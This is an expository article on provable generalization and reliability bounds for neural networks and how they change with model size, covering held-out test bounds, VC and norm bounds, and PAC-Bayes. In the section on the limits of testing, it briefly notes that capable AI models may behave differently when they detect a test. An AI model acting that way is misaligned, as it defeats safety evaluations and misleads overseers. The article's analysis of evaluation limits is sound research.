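# Formal performance guarantees for neural networks and how they change with model size

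## What a performance guarantee says and what it means for a model to grow

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The parameters determine which output each input produces. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, computing a loss (a number that is large when the output is bad), and changing the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Small networks have thousands of parameters, and large language models have many billions.

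A network can fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so the goal is low population risk, which is the average loss on new data from the same source. Nobody can compute this risk exactly, because only a finite sample from the source is available. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the average training loss.

A formal performance guarantee, or certificate, is a proved bound on how well a network performs, together with the computation that establishes it. If a classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 test images, that count is a measurement of those images only. A theorem about sampling can turn the count into a certificate that the classifier mislabels at most 3.5% of images from the same source, with 99% confidence. Another kind of certificate is a proof, based on the network's arithmetic, that no change of a given size to a particular image can alter the label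 the classifier gives it.

### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee can concern the average over a distribution of inputs, or every input in a set. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) explains the difference for ordinary software in terms of the set of inputs on which a program fails. Standard verification checks whether that set is empty, while reliability estimation estimates its probability. A single failing input refutes a claim about every input but has almost no effect on a claim about the average. For classifiers, the usual claim about every input is local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

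*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes Boolean guarantees, where the method either proves a property or returns a counterexample, from statistical guarantees, which come with a stated error tolerance. A statistical guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, for some small δ chosen in advance. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and computed a bound at δ = 0.01, about ten at most would get a false bound.

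Whether a guarantee covers average performance or every input does not determine whether it holds with certainty or only with some probability. Ray and Thakkar's tool computed average-case rates exactly, with no sampling error, for 59 of 126 benchmark programs. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it. Its guarantees cover every input within a given distance of the original, but they hold only with probability 1 − δ.

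A theorem may also cover a different network from the one a practitioner uses. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of statistical guarantees, control the average error over an ensemble of networks, but a practitioner usually wants the error of one, as *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) points out. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of a language model after its parameters are rounded to a few bits and its predictions are mixed with uniform guesses. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) certifies a "student" network that learned from a "teacher" network's samples, not the teacher.

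A guarantee for the substitute can be extended to the original network. If the original errs on an input that the substitute gets right, the two disagree on that input. The original's error rate is therefore at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate at which they disagree, and unlabelled examples are enough to bound the disagreement. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this method in *Bound to Disagree* to build certificates for unmodified networks. The disagreement term adds little to the bound only if the substitute's predictions closely match the original's.

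### Tightness, vacuity and cost

Tightness is how close a proved bound comes to the true value, measured as a difference or a ratio. The loosest bounds are vacuous, meaning they are no better than what anyone knows without looking at the network. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of an upper bound of more than 100% on a classifier's error. For a language model, the natural threshold is the loss from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of V tokens. That loss is ln V nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or roughly 10.8 nats when V is 50,000.

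Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a bound is nonvacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports nonvacuous bounds for networks of up to 600 million parameters, using a method that divides the input space into regions. Bazinet and colleagues list the same approach as vacuous in their comparison.

A certificate also requires holding examples back from training, doing more computation, or giving up some performance to make the network easier to certify. The certificate of Qiu and colleagues, for instance, takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training.

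A bound may improve with scale simply because the larger network performs better, so the true value and the bound fall together. It may also improve because the gap between them shrinks, and only then does the bound become tighter.

### More parameters, more data, or the same loss

Whether a certificate improves as models grow depends on what else changes along with the number of parameters N.

If you add parameters while keeping the training data fixed, even the true performance depends on how the model is trained. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes on the same 200 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, using values up to about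 30 times the usual one, and loss fell steadily with size. A bound that depends only on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D assigns both recipes the same penalty, so it does not reflect the difference between them.

In practice, developers of large language models usually increase parameters and data together. The reasoning starts from an empirical formula for loss,

loss ≈ E + u/N^α + v/D^β,

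where E is the part that no model can remove and u, v, α and β are fitted constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Minimizing the loss for a given amount of compute, with α and β nearly equal, gives D/N ≈ (v/u)^(1/α), a ratio that hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recovers the familiar 20 tokens per parameter from α ≈ 0.35 and v ≈ 2.85u.

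This is compute-optimal training, and 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. On newer data sets, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds a ratio of 10 to 12, also stable as compute grows. Many deployed models are trained on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900.

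A comparison at fixed loss compares models of different sizes at the point in training where each reaches the same loss. Larger models reach it with fewer training tokens. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found, in experiments on simplified data sets, that models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss could still differ in how well they did on later tasks.

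If a bound's penalty is proportional to parameters per training token, N/D, the effect of doubling the parameters depends on how the amount of training data changes. On fixed data, the penalty doubles. Under compute-optimal training, it stays the same because the data doubles too. At fixed loss, it more than doubles because the larger model needs fewer tokens to reach that loss. A claim that a guarantee "tightens with size" therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison was made. Qiu and colleagues made all three comparisons using a complexity measure that does not count parameters, and the larger models had better guarantees in each.

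Proofs about every input in a set do not use training examples. Model growth affects these proofs through the layer width n and the number of layers L that they have to cover.

### The held-out test bound

The simplest certificate for population risk needs only fresh data. Langford (2005) proves it in a few lines in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. The tester sets aside m labelled examples, finishes training the network without them, and then counts the number of errors, k, that it makes on them. Because the examples are drawn independently and the network was final before testing, it errs on each example independently with probability p, its true error rate, so k follows a binomial distribution.

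An upper bound on the true error rate is the largest value of p for which k or fewer errors would have had a probability of at least δ. The bound is wrong only if the sample had unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a formula. The probability that the observed rate k/m falls short of p by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

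p ≤ k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61 and the margin is √(4.61/20,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The classifier got 2% of its test images wrong, and adding the margin gives the 3.5% bound.

The formula for the held-out bound does not include the parameter count N, so a network with a thousand parameters and one with a trillion get the same margin from the same test, however the model grew. The bound is therefore the baseline for every method that uses the network's internals.

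This baseline is hard to beat. Langford calls the binomial version "essentially, perfectly tight", and it tightens a little as networks improve, whereas Hoeffding's formula is pessimistic when errors are few. For the same m and δ, a sharper formula in the same tutorial gives a margin of about 1.05 percentage points at 10% observed error and 0.4 points at 1%.

The derivation fails if the examples influenced the choice of network in any way. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) explains that fixing the network independently of the sample removes the number of candidate networks from the bound. If a team instead uses one test set to pick the best of M networks, the bound must hold for all M at once. Each network's bound may then fail with probability at most δ/M, which adds ln M to ln(1/δ) under the square root. With a thousand candidates, the margin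 rises from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Training chooses among far more networks than that, which is how model size enters bounds that rely on the training examples.

### Where testing runs out

A test with no errors at all gives a much stronger result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of m clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting this equal to δ gives

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

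Ten thousand trials without a failure certify a failure rate below about 0.046% at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit after m clean trials is about 3/m. Certifying a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 clean trials, and certifying one below one in a billion takes three billion, a figure Ray and Thakkar also calculate.

Aviation allows 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, a threshold that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats as a public, normative choice that engineering alone cannot settle. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A single copy would have to run for over a million years to reach its first expected failure, and 10,000 copies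 in parallel would still need 114 years. To meet this standard, a controller that reads ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Neural networks can often run faster than real time, which shortens testing, but someone must still supply billions of independent, realistic inputs and judge the outputs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic, on a smaller scale, to safety tests that use prompts meant to provoke harmful output from AI models. AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 such prompts, is large enough to certify a harm rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and a run with no harmful output would lower that limit to just under 0.6%. But if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full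 rate.

A partial proof can reduce the number of trials needed. Ray and Thakkar show that if a proof covers all inputs except a region of probability w, testing need only cover that region, and the number of trials is multiplied by w. With w = 0.001, three billion trials become three million. Their method works on small integer programs, but applying it to a neural network would first require a proof covering nearly the whole input distribution. Another option is to estimate the probability of rare failures without sampling them, but such an estimate is not a proof.

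All of this assumes that the test inputs come from the distribution the network will meet in use. Langford calls independent draws from that distribution the only unverifiable assumption in the model. If users, cameras or markets change, the bound still holds for the old distribution but may not hold for the new one. Kaur adds a problem specific to capable AI models, which can behave differently when they detect a test. In that case, more test prompts of the same sort do not help.

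A low average failure rate also doesn't protect against someone looking for failures. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, often occupy "a negligibly small portion of the input space", according to *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). Random testing will almost never find them, but an attacker searches for them deliberately. Ruling them out requires a proof that covers every input in the set.

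Examples held out for testing are not used for training. Practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 percent of their data this way, according to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025). This hardly matters when data is plentiful, but it can hurt when data is scarce. In the small-data experiments of *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), the held-out method gave the tightest guarantees, but its classifiers had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes ones.

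Finally, a test result does not explain why a network generalizes. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) says that a bound that merely reflects low error on held-out data offers "no explanation for generalization at all". *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes an unwritten standard among theorists that an explanation should use only the information the learner had, so that it cannot be a held-out bound in another form. A bound that meets this standard can use only the training examples and the finished network, and it must account for all the other networks that training could have produced.

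## Bounds from parameter counts and weight norms

When a team uses one test set to choose among M networks, its error bound has to include ln M. The same correction applies to training, which chooses among all the networks an architecture can represent. If a computer stores each of N parameters in b bits, there are at most 2^(bN) such networks, so ln M is at most bN ln 2. For 100 million 32-bit parameters and m = 50,000 training examples, the upper bound on the true error rate is the training error rate plus √(ln M / 2m), which is about 149. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound holds for any classifier.

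This is a simple case of uniform convergence. A uniform convergence bound holds, with probability 1 − δ, for every network in a class at once, so it holds for whichever network training picks, without any analysis of the training algorithm. But the margin added to the training error must be wide enough for the network whose training error most understates its true error, and that understatement can be greater in a larger class.

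### Counting parameters

Counting bit patterns overcounts, because many settings of the parameters label the data identically. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labelings instead. A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each input, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC-dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Once m is well above d, the number of possible labelings grows like a power of m instead of doubling with each example. The generalization gap is then at most about √(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor. When m is below d, the theory gives no useful bound.

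*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) bounds d for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. With N parameters in L layers, d is at most a constant times N L log N, and some networks of that size reach a constant times N L log(N/L). These networks store strings of labels in the binary digits of their weights, and successive layers read out a few digits at a time, so depth increases d.

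With N = 100 million and m = 50,000 again, d/m is 2,000 even without the factor L log N, and its square root is about 45, or 4,500 percentage points. With 20 layers, N L log₂ N is about 53 billion, so the bound would fall below 100% only with more examples than that, up to a constant factor. A better proof could not help much in general, because the lower bound on d is nearly as large.

The VC bound also loosens as models grow, whether one compares them on fixed data, under compute-optimal training or at a fixed loss. When the data grows in proportion to the parameter count N, the linear factor of N cancels, but the factor L log N remains.

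### The random-label experiment

The bound might be made useful if training only reached a small, simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much standard networks can memorize. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, with random ones and trained with the same settings they used for the true labels. Without regularization (techniques such as weight decay that discourage overfitting), an Inception network with 1.6 million parameters fitted the true labels perfectly and classified 85.75% of test images correctly. When trained on the random labels, it also fitted them perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

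On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Weight decay did not stop Inception from memorizing CIFAR-10, but it did stop AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + k parameters can fit any labels on m distinct inputs of k numbers each. Fitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images this way takes only about 103,000 parameters.

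These results also undermine bounds based on Rademacher complexity, a refinement of VC-dimension that depends on the training inputs. Rademacher complexity is the agreement between random labels of +1 and −1 and the network in the class that fits them best, averaged over all labelings. If a class can fit almost any random labels, its complexity is close to the maximum of 1 and the resulting bound is vacuous.

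*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the networks that training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, the generalization gap would be small for any labels. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero. A bound that assigns the same gap to the true-label and random-label networks must therefore allow for a gap of about 90 points for both. A useful bound has to depend on something that differs between them.

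### Weight norms and margins

The size of the weights is one candidate. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined it with the margin, which is the amount by which the score for the correct label exceeds the highest other score. For every margin threshold γ, their theorem gives, up to constants, logarithms and a small term for δ,

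error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + rR / (γ√m),

R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × ( Σ (tᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here r is the typical length of an input vector. The spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer i can stretch a vector. The quantity tᵢ is the sum, over all neurons in the layer, of the distance between a neuron's incoming weights and a reference fixed in advance, such as zero or the initial weights.

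The parameter count appears only inside the logarithms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that the margin is meaningful only relative to the weight norms. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any predicted label. It also multiplies s_L by ten, so the ratio R/γ stays the same if the reference is zero.

The product over layers comes from the proof, which replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list so that there are finitely many networks to count. A small replacement error in the first layer passes through all the later ones, and each can stretch it by up to its spectral norm. The product describes the worst case, in which the direction that each layer stretches most feeds into the direction that the next layer stretches most. If every spectral norm is 2, the product is about a thousand for 10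 layers and about a million for 20. Even if every norm is 1, the second factor of R grows as L^(3/2) when the layers are alike. (The product also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which has a separate use in certifying robustness.)

This bound does change when the labels are random. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalization gap, and the margins, divided by R, were clearly smaller for random labels. They used the bound to compare the difficulty of data sets and did not present it as a certified error rate.

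*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids some of the worst-case stretching by tracking the features that each layer actually produces. Its bound can be exponentially smaller than one based on the product of spectral norms. Because the spectral-norm bound is very large, even this improvement does not by itself make the new bound nonvacuous.

### A bound that falls with width

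In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A network with 128 units reached zero training error, yet much wider networks did better on test images. The earlier norm bounds eventually rose with width. The spectral bound rose mainly because of t₁, the sum of distances for the hidden layer. If n neurons each move a distance β from their initial weights, t₁ is nβ, whereas the Euclidean length of the whole change is only √n × β.

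Their own bound treats each hidden unit separately. Leaving out constants, the penalty is

(1/(γ√m)) × Σⱼ αⱼ (rβⱼ + uⱼ),

where βⱼ is the distance that the unit's incoming weights moved during training, αⱼ is the length of its outgoing weight vector, and uⱼ is the typical size of its input signal at initialization. In the experiments, both α and β shrank faster than 1/√n as the networks widened, because each unit had less work to do. The sum therefore fell even though it had more terms. This was the only bound in the comparison that kept falling, up to networks of about 100 million parameters.

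The bound was still vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues report capacity values "much larger than the number of training samples", m, so the penalty, roughly √(capacity/m), exceeds 1. Extending the result to all values of α and β adds a term of about √(n/m), which is 0.81 before constants at 32,768 units and 50,000 examples. A variant of the theorem largely removes this term for very wide networks. They also proved a lower bound that matches the main term, so further progress would need a narrower class of networks, not just a better proof. The result covers only two-layer networks.

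Sources disagree about whether any norm bound is nonvacuous in practice. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits earlier norm-based work with nonvacuous estimates for practical networks. Bazinet and colleagues describe norm bounds as generally vacuous, or impossible to compute because they contain unknown constants. The values Neyshabur and colleagues calculated support the second view. The well-known nonvacuous results come from PAC-Bayes bounds that researchers optimized numerically for a given network, and those bounds penalize information instead of size.

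### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that more training data can make a bound larger, when it should at least make it smaller. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on different amounts of data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10.

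Test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m, so the spectral bound and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least about 4.8. Parameter-count bounds instead shrink as 1/√m. The norm bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

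Nagarajan and Kolter then built an example in which every uniform convergence bound fails. Each input has a few coordinates that carry its label and many more that contain only noise. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a linear classifier. On any input, the label coordinates contribute 4 to the score for the correct answer. On a training input, the noise coordinates contribute about 32 more, because the classifier has added that input's noise to its weights. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, so the test error is close to zero.

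If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input, the label coordinates still contribute 4, but the noise contributes about −32, so the classifier misclassifies the entire reversed data set. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed data set was exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of possible training sets, but on the rest it must hold for every network in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, the remaining sets include some data set and its reversed version. The classifier trained on the original has almost no test error but 100% error on the reversed set, so the bound must be close to 100%. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with low test error.

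A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the usual way, showed the same behaviour. Its task was to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the nearest spot on the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points, which rarely affect new inputs.

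The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the true error. Existing techniques all give two-sided bounds, or bounds that are no smaller in these examples, but the argument may not cover a truly one-sided method. The result also does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate for the trained classifier. The surrogate has lower training accuracy but a smaller generalization gap, for instance because it leaves out the noise the classifier memorized. Surrogates of this kind belong to classes with small uniform bounds, and a bound on the surrogate yields one on the original classifier. On this view, uniform convergence remains useful, but someone has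 to find the right surrogate for each kind of network.

### Ranking networks instead of bounding them

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it ranked networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main experiment used 2,187 combinations of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, on CIFAR-10. Training stopped at the same loss each time, so that a measure could not predict the generalization gap just by reflecting differences in training loss. The paper then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by actual generalization gap, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for complete reversal.

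| Measure | All settings | Only depth varies | Only width varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Larger networks had smaller generalization gaps, so measures that rise with size ranked the networks backwards. The spectral bound did worst of these five. Path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, did much better. So did sharpness, which reflects how small a change to the weights can raise the training error. But these results are correlations, and a measure can rank networks well without guaranteeing the performance of any of them.

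Measures that do well on average can also fail in individual settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from the same study in each experimental setting separately. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. Some were fairly reliable across 90% of the settings on SVHN alone, but none was robust across both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

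### Limits on any formula of this kind

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any formula could accurately estimate the true error using only the training set, the trained network and the class it came from. If the class has VC-dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, no such formula can be reliably within about 1/8 of the true error for all training algorithms and data distributions.

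To see why, take d inputs that the class shatters and draw the training set from them, so that at least half of the inputs never appear in it. Suppose the trained network fits the training set perfectly. If the algorithm outputs this network whatever the data, and the true labels happen to match it everywhere, its error is zero. If the algorithm instead picked it at random from all the networks that fit, it is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its error is about 1/4 or more. The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error must also be the same, and it will be off by about 1/8 in at least one case.

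Even when the training algorithm is known, its error cannot always be estimated accurately from the training examples. Gastpar and colleagues showed this for parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. An algorithm can favour some parities and learn those from few examples. But those examples are not enough to tell whether the true function is one of the favoured ones, so any estimate of the algorithm's error will be off by at least 1/4 in a substantial share of cases.

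Gastpar and colleagues list several objections to their own conclusion. Their definition of an overparameterized network may not fit the cases that matter, and some published bounds may fall outside the theorem. One can also argue that a bound need not be tight everywhere, since anyone can compute it for a given network to check whether it is tight there. The last objection is strong because the theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for any particular network. It implies only that a bound on a large network can be tight in some cases only if it is loose in others. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that authors state which distributions or algorithms their bound is meant for.

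### Removing the model from the bound

The bound in *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) relies on assumptions about the data rather than the network. If a training algorithm is deterministic and ignores the order of the examples, its output depends only on how many times each possible example occurs in the training set. The algorithm therefore can't produce more networks than there are possible sets of these counts, however many parameters the networks have. If a few examples carry most of the probability, only a limited number of these sets are likely, and the bound can be based on that number.

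The bound depends on the Rényi entropy of the data, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The exponential of this entropy acts as an effective number of distinct examples. In the simplest case, with K possible examples, m training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap is at most of order √(K ln m / 2m). The parameter count N does not appear, so the bound does not change as the model grows. The bound also accounts for the random-label result. With ten categories, random labels multiply the effective number of examples by ten, which raises the amount of data needed about tenfold.

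The theorem assumes independent examples, a bounded loss, data with finite entropy and at most countably many possible examples. The last condition always holds on a computer. The theorem also requires deterministic training, which is more restrictive because it excludes stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the usual methods for training large networks. Suzuki and Wang leave the extension to such methods for future work.

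The main difficulty is that the number of training examples must be at least comparable to the effective number of distinct examples, so the training set has to cover much of what the network will ever encounter. Suzuki and Wang prove that this requirement cannot be improved in general, since in the worst case learning fails with less than half that number of examples. If 50,000 independently drawn images contain no repeats, the effective number is probably at least in the hundreds of millions, and for natural images it is likely to be far larger. Suzuki and Wang conclude that measuring the entropy could not, in practice, explain why existing models succeed, because a reliable estimate would take at least as much data as the bound requires.

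## PAC-Bayes bounds and the choice of prior

The ln M penalty for choosing among M networks comes from giving every network's bound an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares can differ. Before looking at the data, a team can give each network h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to 1, and let the bound for h fail with probability δP(h). The probability that any bound fails is still at most δ, but ln M becomes ln(1/P(h)). For a network with a weight of one half, this is only about 0.7 nats, however many other networks there are. The bound is tighter when training ends at a network that was given a larger weight.

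PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, extend this idea to networks with continuously varying parameters, where any single setting has a weight of zero. The weighting P is called the prior. The bound applies to a second distribution over networks, the posterior Q, which the team can choose after training. To classify an input, one draws a network at random from Q and uses its answer. Q is usually the trained parameters plus random noise.

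### The theorem

The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

KL(Q‖P) = average, over networks w drawn from Q, of ln( q(w) / p(w) ),

where q and p are the probability densities of Q and P. The ratio q(w)/p(w) is the factor by which the posterior makes a network more likely than the prior did. The divergence is zero if Q and P are the same, and large if Q concentrates on networks that were improbable under P. If Q consists of a single network from a finite list, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as before.

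Let e be the true error rate of networks drawn from Q and ê their average error rate on the m training examples. In the version that Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, take from Andreas Maurer, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

kl(ê‖e) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

Here kl(ê‖e) is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities ê and e. It is at least 2(e − ê)², which gives a simpler but looser bound:

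e ≤ ê + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / 2m ).

The proof starts with one fixed network and lets f be m times the coin divergence between its training error and its true error. The training error is an average over m independent examples, so large values of f are exponentially unlikely, and the average of e^f over all possible training sets is at most 2√m. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error rate.) The bound still holds after averaging over networks drawn from P, because P does not depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^f under P is at most 2√m/δ.

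The next step moves from P to Q. For any function f and any Q,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f under P ).

Concentrating Q on networks where f is large raises the average of f, but it also raises the divergence of Q from P. Combining the two steps bounds the average coin divergence under Q. Because the coin divergence is convex, the coin divergence between the average error rates is no larger, and dividing by m gives the theorem. The probabilistic part of the argument involves only P, so one can choose Q by any method, even after seeing the data.

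### Distance and noise

Suppose that the prior adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of a starting network w₀, and the posterior adds the same amount of noise to the trained network w. For any network v, the log ratio of the densities is (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²) / 2σ². When v comes from Q, the first squared distance averages ‖w − w₀‖² + Nσ² and the second averages Nσ². The terms in N cancel, so

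KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ².

The divergence is the squared distance that training moved the parameters, divided by twice the noise variance. If the distance is 10 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats. With m = 60,000, the penalty in the simpler bound is √(5,000/120,000) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and the term in δ hardly changes it. Halving the standard deviation multiplies the divergence by four and doubles the penalty to 0.41. If the noisy networks make no training errors, the original form of the theorem gives a much tighter bound of about 8%.

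The parameter count N matters only through how far training moves the parameters and how much noise they tolerate. At a fixed noise level, doubling N doubles the divergence if each parameter still moves by the same amount, but the divergence stays constant if each parameter's movement shrinks as 1/√N. Tolerating a fixed noise level is demanding for a large network. With a million parameters, noise of 0.1 on each one displaces the network by about 100, ten times as far as training moved it. The network must still classify well after this displacement, so most random changes of this size must have little effect on its output.

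The cancellation also requires the two noise levels to match. If a parameter tolerates only half the prior's noise, it adds about 0.32 nats even if training never moved it. A million such parameters add about 320,000 nats, which would make the bound vacuous for a data set of 60,000 examples.

### The first nonvacuous bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Langford and Caruana had used the same approach in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then minimized the bound itself with 200,000 steps of gradient descent, adjusting the centre of the posterior and a separate noise level for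 each parameter. This increased the noise wherever the network could tolerate it.

Centring the prior on the network's random initial parameters instead of on zero made the bounds much tighter. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so the same function appears at many places in parameter space. Ideally, the divergence between posterior and prior would count all these copies together, but that calculation is intractable. Random initialization distinguishes the neurons from one another, and training is unlikely to undo this, so the initial parameters are a better guess than zero at where training will end.

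| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Divergence (nats) | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

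The table reports the noisy networks' errors. Without noise, the networks that learned the true labels misclassified 1.3% to 1.8% of test images. The bounds are about five to seven times the noisy networks' test error, so they are loose, but they do change with the labels. Random labels raised the divergence by a factor of about 39.

On this fixed data set, the bound loosened as the networks grew. Among the networks with two hidden layers, the parameter count rose about sevenfold and the divergence rose by about half, while the test error hardly changed. This growth is much slower than in a bound based on counting parameters.

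### Training the prior on part of the data

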